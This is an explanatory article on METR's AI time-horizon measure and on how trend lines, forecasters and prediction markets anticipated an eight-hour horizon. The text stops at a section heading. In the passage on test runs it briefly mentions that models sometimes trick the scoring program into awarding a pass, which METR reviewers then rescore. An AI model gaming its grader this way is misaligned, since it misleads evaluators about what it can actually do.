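# When AI Models Would Reach an Eight-Hour Time Horizon on METR's Tasks: The Forecasts and the Result

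## What an eight-hour time horizon measures

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. The best model at the time had a horizon of 59 minutes, and people began to forecast when the figure would reach eight hours, about one workday. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, by METR's point estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours. The forecasts can now be compared with a result, though how well each did depends partly on what the eight hours measure and what counts as reaching them.

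### The tasks and the people who time them

The original measurement, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The team wrote the remaining 66, called SWAA, so that it could also rank models too weak for longer tasks. Each is a single step that takes one to 30 seconds. In January 2026, METR replaced this suite, called TH1, with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks and more long ones (METR, 2026).

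One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a Python program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold gain, by writing custom code for graphics chips. Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures, that a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each.

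A program scores every attempt. For tasks that receive a grade instead of a pass or fail, METR sets a threshold at human level. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, and any lower score counts as a failure.

METR researcher David Rein explained the choice of field to Filan (2026) in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR is most concerned about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, so it wants to measure the skills that research needs. AI developers also concentrate on these skills, and programs can check the results. Rein said it was basically legitimate to object that models do worse in fields to which developers pay less attention.

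METR measures how long a task takes by timing paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and for the HCAST tasks they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs 4 hours and another needs 16, the human time is √(4 × 16) = 8 hours, while the ordinary average would be 10. Rein explains that a few people take much longer than the rest, and METR does not want them to dominate the figure. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

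Leaving out the failed attempts is more contentious. Kwa and colleagues could use 286 of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks. Rein defends this by arguing that people fail for reasons that reveal little about the task: they have never used an essential tool, they get bored, or they quit to earn a bonus on something easier. But a person who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task takes them more than ten. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that including the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's convention of leaving them out therefore makes horizons shorter and an eight-hour crossing later.

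For some tasks nobody produced a usable time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, and it is far higher among the longest ones. The RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours by stipulation. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily have a true length of three hours or twenty.

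### From test runs to a number of hours

The model then attempts the same tasks. METR runs it inside a scaffold, software that lets the model issue commands and see the results. METR repeated each task about eight times in the original paper, and its current page gives the number as six. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program into awarding a pass, and rescore them where necessary.

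This gives a success rate for each task. To turn the rates into a single figure, METR fits a logistic curve to them, which Nguyen and Fithian write in this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the model's predicted chance of success on it. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. Each model has its own a and b. With t in hours, a is the log odds of success on a one-hour task, and b is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the a and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks that have many similar tasks in the suite.

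The 50% time horizon follows directly. At p = 1/2 the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so a = b log₂(t), and therefore

t = 2^(a/b)

An invented model with a = 1.8 and b = 0.6 has a/b = 3, so its 50% time horizon is 2³ = 8 hours. Its 80% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 80%. The odds of success at that length are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and log 4 is about 1.386, so log₂(t) = (1.8 − 1.386)/0.6 ≈ 0.69 and t ≈ 1.6 hours, or 97 minutes. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for real models in 2025.

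That ratio depends on b alone. A second invented model, with a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, also has a 50% horizon of eight hours, but its curve is flatter and its 80% horizon is 43 minutes.

| Human time of task | Predicted success, a = 1.8, b = 0.6 | Predicted success, a = 1.2, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 40% |
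| 32 hours | 23% | 31% |

Most people would prefer the first model for everyday work, although both have the same headline figure. The table also illustrates a warning in METR's January note. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. A model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because its curve has become flatter.

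The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on TH1.1 and found it roughly right over most of the range, but not between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models. By their analysis, a model can raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Eight hours is well above the range where the assumption fails.

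### What eight hours does not mean

The eight hours are how long a task takes a person, and they express how difficult the task is. The most common misreading, which METR explicitly rejects on its page, is that the model works on its own for eight hours. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would write and revise.

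Much of the 50% in a 50% time horizon reflects which tasks a model can do, and less of it reflects chance variation between runs. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't have an even chance on each eight-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

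The person in METR's comparison has the relevant skills but is new to the project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. If that ratio held generally, a maintainer would need about half an hour to just over an hour and a half for work that takes a newcomer eight hours.

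METR also denies that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs, or do a day's work in any given job. Most jobs involve other people, and a program can't score success in them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, scarce resources or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Among HCAST tasks, each additional kind of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Horizons also vary by field. METR's January note puts them 40 to 100 times lower for work that involves looking at a screen and operating a computer, so an eight-hour horizon would correspond to between five and 12 minutes for such work.

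Even within software, a 50% horizon of eight hours does not mean that every shorter task can be handed to a model. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. It does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, and a handful of faulty tasks would ruin the result.

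### Which day counts as the crossing

METR's chart plots each model's point estimate at its release date, which Kwa and colleagues define as the day the developer first announced the model publicly. The natural crossing date is therefore the release date of the first model whose 50% point estimate is eight hours or more. That model is Opus 4.6. Other rules for choosing the date are defensible, and some give very different answers.

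The choice of success rate matters most. METR's corrected figures for Opus 4.6 are 11 hours and 59 minutes at 50%, and a little over one hour at 80%. If "can do a day's work" means "can usually do it", this model fell far short of eight hours.

Using the publication date instead of the release date makes a smaller difference, but it can change how a market with a fixed deadline resolves. METR added Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February 2026. It typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes much later, and never measures some models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without giving a time horizon for either. A model can therefore be capable of reaching eight hours without METR publishing a result that shows it.

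METR computes a 95% interval by repeatedly resampling its data (groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs) and refitting the curve. Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which would fail a cautious rule requiring the lower end to reach eight hours. A lenient rule requiring only the upper end to reach eight hours would have counted GPT-5, whose interval on TH1.1 extended to 480 minutes (eight hours) although its point estimate was 214 minutes. The cautious rule is also hard to apply. METR's intervals have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction, so a model would need a point estimate of around 16 hours to satisfy it, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 are unreliable.

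Changing the task suite can push a model's estimated horizon past eight hours even if the model stays the same. When METR went from TH1 to TH1.1, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 289 to 320 minutes, but fell by more than half for one version of GPT-4. A 55% rise would take an estimate of five hours and ten minutes to eight hours. METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Forecasts made in 2025 were for horizons measured on TH1, but the result that settled them was measured on TH1.1.

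## Dates implied by METR's trend line

The simplest way to forecast when models would reach an eight-hour time horizon is to start from a recent frontier model and assume that time horizons will keep doubling as fast as before. With METR's figures for 2025 models, this gives dates between late December 2025 and mid-December 2026. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, close to the early end. Most of the spread comes from the choice of past period to extrapolate.

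### Seven months or three and a half

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's 50% time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 they estimated a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The line runs from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Later models lowered the estimate only slightly, to 207 days in a revised version of the paper that adds OpenAI's o3 and to 196 days in a fit that METR published in January 2026.

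The newest models lay above the line, however. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic drew on the March paper for a doubling time of about 3.5 months from 2024 onward. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) mentions a possible acceleration to four months. The revised paper gives 143 days for 2024 models. These figures differ by up to a third because they are based on so few models, six frontier models in the original paper and seven in the revision. Kwa and colleagues therefore had little confidence in the faster trend, although they found o3 further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

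By January 2026, METR had almost a year of further results and estimated that time horizons on TH1 had doubled every 109 days since 2024. The table gives the time horizons of the models that held the record in 2025, in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Release date | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
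| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 114 (56–215) | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Opus 4.1 held the record for two days. METR's first figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes, which it later revised to 56.

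### From a doubling time to a date

A model with a horizon of h minutes needs log₂(480 / h) doublings to reach eight hours. If each doubling takes D days, then

crossing date = release date + D × log₂(480 / h)

Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon, reaching eight hours takes 3.10 doublings (480/56 ≈ 8.57). At 212 days per doubling, that is 657 days, which gives 13 December 2026. At 109 days per doubling, it is 338 days, which gives 28 January 2026. Starting from GPT-5, it takes only 1.80 doublings, which gives 23 August 2026 at the slower rate (381 days) and 19 February 2026 at the faster one (196 days).

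| Starting model (TH1) | Doublings needed | At 212 days | At 165 days | At 109 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.10 | 13 December 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 28 January 2026 |
| o3 | 2.35 | 28 August 2026 | 9 May 2026 | 28 December 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 23 August 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.73 | 28 April 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 12 February 2026 |

The middle rate, 165 days, is METR's TH1 estimate for the period since 2023.

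The doubling time matters most when many doublings remain. Shortening it from 212 days to 109 makes the forecast date ten and a half months earlier if the starting model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only two and a half months earlier if it is Opus 4.5. If the starting model's true horizon is half the measured one, the crossing comes one doubling time later, whichever model the forecast starts from. With a 212-day doubling time, the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, 28 to 94 minutes, is alone enough to spread the forecast over a year, from July 2026 to July 2027.

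The columns also show how a forecast with a fixed doubling time would have changed as new models came out. With a doubling time of 212 days, every new model in the table moves the crossing earlier, by almost eight months in total. With 109 days, the date moves earlier with o3, later with GPT-5 and earlier with Opus 4.5, but never shifts by more than about eight weeks. The 212-day forecast needed correcting in the same direction every time, so its doubling time was probably too long. This pattern was visible before Opus 4.6 came out.

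The last column uses some hindsight, because METR derived the 109-day doubling time partly from the models in the table. A forecaster in spring 2025 would have worked from the 59-minute horizon and Lifland and Jurkovic's 3.5-month doubling time, which together give 12 January 2026. The revised paper's 143-day doubling time would have given early May. Both dates are still much closer to the result than 27 November 2026, the date the long-run slope gives from the same 59 minutes.

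A forecaster could also read the date off the fitted line instead of extrapolating from one model. The March paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon (167 working hours) was late 2029. Eight hours is 4.4 doublings below that. At 212 days per doubling, the line reaches eight hours about two and a half years earlier, around spring 2027. This is later than the date extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet because that model was already above the line.

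The statistical uncertainty in the long-run slope is too small to account for the forecast's error. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes, the doubling times at the two ends of the original interval, 171 and 249 days, imply reaching eight hours in August 2026 and April 2027, respectively. The interval accounts for the limited data behind the past trend, but Kwa and colleagues warned that their extrapolations did not account for a change in the trend.

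Judging a forecast by its crossing date can also make it look too accurate, because models are released at intervals and a new one can have a horizon well above eight hours. A 212-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of just under three hours on 5 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was released, and a 109-day doubling time gives about eight hours and 25 minutes. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so by that figure even the faster trend underestimated it.

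### How new tasks changed the slope

When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, the doubling times changed as well as the individual horizons. The doubling times below are in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-run figure hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that it is robust. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both fits use the same old estimates for those models.

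The shorter periods changed because the estimates for early models fell while those for recent models rose. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes on TH1 to 3.5 on TH1.1. In the 986 days between its release and that of Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1, so the doubling time measured from these two models alone drops from 172 days to 151.

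A change of tasks can do this because two tasks that take a person equally long can be very different in difficulty for a model. Weak models' time horizons fall if the short tasks in a new suite are harder for models than the old ones, and strong models' horizons rise if the long tasks are easier. METR thinks the new tasks probably do have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its new testing software accounts for only a small part of the change in time horizons.

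The 131 days lie just inside the TH1 interval, but METR points out that this comparison is a misleading way to judge whether the difference is only noise. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

Changing the human times affects the slope much less. When ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with different treatments of those times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would shift the eight-hour crossing by more than four months at 109 days per doubling and by more than eight months at 212. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope.

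On TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, three doublings short of eight hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend reaches eight hours on 24 March 2026. With a doubling time of 89 days, the steepest slope in the table, it reaches eight hours on 18 November 2025. That slope was too steep, at least from this starting point, because Opus 4.5 came out six days after that date with a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes.

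### Which slope to trust

The long-run slope was based on better data than the slope from six models, which could change a lot with the next release. It covered six years in which models' time horizons rose from seconds to an hour and the computing power used to train the leading models grew at least 10,000-fold.

Around 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, rewarding the model when the finished task was correct. Kwa and colleagues thought this might explain the faster growth. They judged it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate than that it would produce a one-off gain, after which growth would slow.

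In August 2025, the evidence seemed to favor the one-off explanation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He noted that the data fitted a single jump with o3 followed by growth close to the historical rate, and he expected a doubling time of about 170 days from then on. The TH1 results support his reading, with the horizon growing at a rate of one doubling every 204 days between o3 and GPT-5.

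Opus 4.5 then broke the pattern, with a doubling time of 102 days since GPT-5, though the pattern may never have been real. On TH1.1 the order reverses, with doubling times of 137 days from o3 to GPT-5 and 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. Rates between two neighbouring models are too noisy to show whether growth has slowed, and here the result depends on which tasks are used.

Nguyen and Fithian found that task length makes little difference to how models perform on tasks of about two to 30 minutes, which raises a different objection to the recent slope. The fit since 2024 includes models with horizons in that range, such as GPT-4o at five to nine minutes, so some of its doublings were easy to achieve. If these had produced the whole acceleration, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes.

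Above 30 minutes, the time horizon kept doubling much faster than every seven months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 115 days on TH1 and 113 on TH1.1. These figures seem the best argument for the recent slope, since they exclude the easy range and barely depend on the task suite. They were available only from December 2025, when METR published its result for Opus 4.5.

Other evidence for faster growth was weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days. The benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easiest problems, which makes early models look less capable than they were and growth look faster.

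### AI 2027's curve

Some forecasters expected superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The best-known example is in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the forecast behind it. Lifland gave superexponential growth and ordinary exponential growth a 45% probability each, and Jurkovic gave them 40% and 50%.

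The AI Futures Project's *beyond the last horizon* points out that people manage long projects by breaking them into stages, using general skills such as planning, organisation and learning. Once a model has those skills, a project twice as long should require few new ones. Extending the time horizon from one second to one day would then take more new skills than extending it from one year to 100,000 years. Kwa and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that an AI that could do every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

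AI 2027's curve follows the 80% time horizon, so its dates are not directly comparable with those above. It starts at 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run and recent slopes, and in the superexponential case each later one takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

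Eight hours is five doublings from 15 minutes. On the superexponential curve, those doublings take 18.4 months, which puts an eight-hour horizon in early September 2026. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the date would be early January 2027, and with seven months it would be January 2028. The doubling times on the superexponential curve add up to no more than 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in late 2028. These dates leave out the further speed-up that Lifland and Jurkovic expected from AI helping with AI research.

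In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter β-redex argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against this model. β-redex read the superexponential line on a published graph as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. The median settings give a much less steep curve, which reaches about 80 minutes by that date. That curve was still somewhat too high, giving 35 minutes for GPT-5's release and about an hour and 40 minutes for that of Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was little more than an hour.

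The same growth, applied to the 50% horizon instead, takes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 59 minutes to eight hours in early March 2026, about four weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. From the same start, the recent doubling time of 3.5 months gives a date about three and a half weeks before that release. This was the closest of the rates available in spring 2025, though by a margin too small to mean much. The long-run trend gives a date almost ten months after the release.

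The near-tie doesn't show whether growth was superexponential, because over three doublings the 10% shortening brings the crossing forward by only about six weeks, much less than the uncertainty in the starting slope. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the practical obstacle that a model learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months for a single attempt.

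By 2026 the case for acceleration had become stronger, at least for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth on software tasks with easily checked results is already superexponential, because models can keep noticing and fixing their mistakes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

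In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues warned that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The update reports a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), almost the same as the TH1 doubling time since 2024. Its interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months excludes seven months.

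## What forecasters and markets expected

Very few people directly forecast when a model would cross eight hours. Prediction markets gave the chance that a model would do so by a deadline. Individual forecasters mostly gave the longest horizon they expected by the end of 2026, which implies a crossing date only if one assumes a growth rate. In the second half of 2025, these forecasts implied a crossing around June 2026, and by January they implied one in late March. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, earlier than almost all of them implied.

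### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a site that collects and scores probability forecasts, seems never to have had a question on when the 50% horizon would reach eight hours. It has three similar-looking questions, all from a group called the Risk Threshold Forecasting community. One, *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025), opened on 25 June 2025 and concerns "a Gemini 2.5 Pro scale model by Google". Its only forecaster gave a median of 18 July 2029 and a 50% chance that the date falls between December 2028 and March 2030. On the second question, about a model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, two forecasters gave 21 July 2027. Metaculus lists no estimate for the third, about a model on the scale of Claude Opus 4.

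These dates can't be used as forecasts of the 50% date, because an 80% horizon of eight hours is much harder to reach than a 50% horizon of the same length. Opus 4.6 fell far short of it. The questions also specify the model's scale and developer. A bigger model that reached eight hours would presumably not count, so forecasters had to guess how soon one company could build a model of mid-2025 size with that ability. With only one or two people answering, the two-year gap between the medians may reflect only who happened to answer.

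### From GPT-5 to the end of 2025

Greenblatt had thought models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. He writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as developers scaled up reinforcement learning and got larger training runs to work. By July he no longer expected this, and his median forecast for GPT-5 was two hours and 45 minutes. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes.

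Greenblatt then cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His expected doubling time of 170 days, counted from GPT-5, implies that models would reach eight hours on about 9 June 2026, four months later than they did. On TH1.1, the horizon doubled about every 104 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, though that rate is rough because Opus 4.6's figure is uncertain. Greenblatt gave only a 10% or 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as his 170 days before models could reliably do month-long tasks. He reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at about 35%.

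One reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run and to match its competitors. Later results have supported that objection. On tdo's thread, β-redex also expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year, but three and a half months later Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's horizon on TH1.

In METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, many of the experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) expected models to saturate RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks by 2027. Saturating those tasks is different from reaching a 50% horizon of eight hours across METR's whole suite.

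The best record of how expectations moved comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the price of an answer serves as the crowd's probability. Its market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers the highest 50% horizon of any model released by 31 August 2026, and METR has two more months to publish the figure. In mid-September 2025, the market's 13 traders put 69% on eight hours or more. A month later, 17 traders put it at 66%.

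| Date | Traders | Under 6 h | 6–8 h | 8–12 h | 12–16 h | 16–24 h | 24 h or more | Total for 8 h or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | 13 | 18% | 12% | 22% | 17% | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Mid-October 2025 | 17 | 16% | 19% | 27% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 66% |
| Mid-December 2025 | 26 | 16% | 28% | 25% | 17% | 11% | 4% | 57% |
| About 7 February 2026 | 32 | 4% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 16% | 5% | 89% |

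The question's author calculated that reaching eight hours by the deadline, starting from GPT-5, would require a doubling time of about seven months. That roughly matched METR's long-run trend, so someone who fully trusted the trend should have put the chance near 50%. The September traders' median was just under 12 hours, which corresponds to faster growth, with a doubling time of about 5.3 months.

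By mid-December, traders on Manifold had cut the chance to 57%, with a median of about nine hours, probably because of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR first put that model at two hours and 42 minutes, only 25 minutes more than GPT-5. The cut was in the wrong direction: Opus 4.5 had been out for three weeks, but METR had not yet published its horizon of nearly five hours. By about 7 February, the chance had risen to 89%. With so few traders, a change of three points means little, but a rise of 32 points after a much better result is easy to interpret as a response to it.

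### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Before METR published the Opus 4.5 result, Nikola, a user of the forum LessWrong, polled METR staff on the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers, and Nikola thought the sample might lean slightly towards people who expected fast progress. The forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure, and the staff gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

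Interpolating between the two averages gives a median of about 22 hours. One reader asked whether this wasn't far above the trend. Another pointed out that it required almost three doublings from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although the doubling time since o3 had been about seven months. The staff evidently expected the doubling time to shorten.

On 14 January 2026, after the Opus 4.5 result, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by 31 December. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a true horizon of around 40 hours, which she expected to be too long for METR to bound accurately. In a later post, Cotra explained that the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and that she had raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. She had some reason for caution, because nearly all the predictions she had made a year earlier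 about AI's benchmark scores for the end of 2025 turned out too high.

Traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* made forecasts close to hers. Around 1 February, 30 of them put the probability of a time horizon above eight hours at some point by the end of the year at 95%, above 16 hours at 71%, above 20 at 53% and above 32 at 23%. The eight-hour forecast was correct, but it was an easy one to make with eleven months left before the deadline.

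The three medians imply dates for crossing eight hours, assuming steady growth from the model that held the record at the time to the forecast level on 31 December.

| Forecasters | Median for end of 2026 | Record at the time | Implied doubling time | Implied crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | about 22 hours | 2 h 42 min | 134 days | mid-June 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | 4 h 49 min | 174 days | end of March 2026 |
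| Manifold, about 1 February 2026 | about 20 hours | 5 h 20 min | about 210 days | late March 2026 |

The median year-end forecasts barely differ, although the record time horizon nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The later forecasts therefore imply a longer doubling time, just when METR was reporting faster growth. Different groups made the forecasts, so individuals may not have changed their minds. But the later forecasters in effect treated Opus 4.5 as a jump ahead of schedule and expected slower growth after it. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's result was evidence against that view.

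### The weeks before the measurement

The crowd's hardest test was Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, because its deadline was close to when models reached eight hours. The market covers models released by 28 February 2026, based on what METR had reported by 30 April. Early in 2026, before 7 February, 67 traders put 57% on six to eight hours, 25% on four to six, and only 17% on eight or more, including 13% on eight to 16. One trader called six to eight hours the obvious bet on current trends, but also offered to buy the answer of 16 hours or more at 30%.

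Together with the August market, this suggests that most traders expected the crossing between March and August. They correctly expected it in 2026 but not as early as February, though they had given that outcome a 17% chance, or about one in six. After METR's result, Manifold's probability for a time horizon of eight to 16 hours rose to 92%.

Once Opus 4.6 was out, people could also estimate its horizon before METR measured it. A forecaster polled followers on Twitter that February, and their estimates averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6, just under the eight-hour mark, and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day.

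The same forecaster then made an estimate from other benchmarks, first extending an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model at the same time, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Next, the forecaster fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using eight models from 2025 and giving more weight to the stronger ones. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 closely, but both were among the eight models used to fit it, so the match is weak evidence that the line could predict a new model's time horizon.

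The method's estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex agreed with the poll, but its estimate for Opus 4.6 was far higher. The forecaster did not believe the Opus estimate because it rested largely on a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, and developers tend to publish the scores that make their models look good. The forecaster's own guesses were 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

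Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. After the forecaster added these scores on 20 February, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, rose. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a forecast of 11 hours.

METR published its own figures the same day. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) records them as 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which METR later corrected to about 12. The poll ranked the two models in the wrong order and greatly underestimated Opus 4.6. The first benchmark estimate ranked them correctly, but the forecaster's discount and the re-analysis both moved the estimates further from METR's figures. This is only one case, but a method that reverses its ranking when one more model is added can't predict the date of a crossing to within a few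 weeks.

### How forecasters revised

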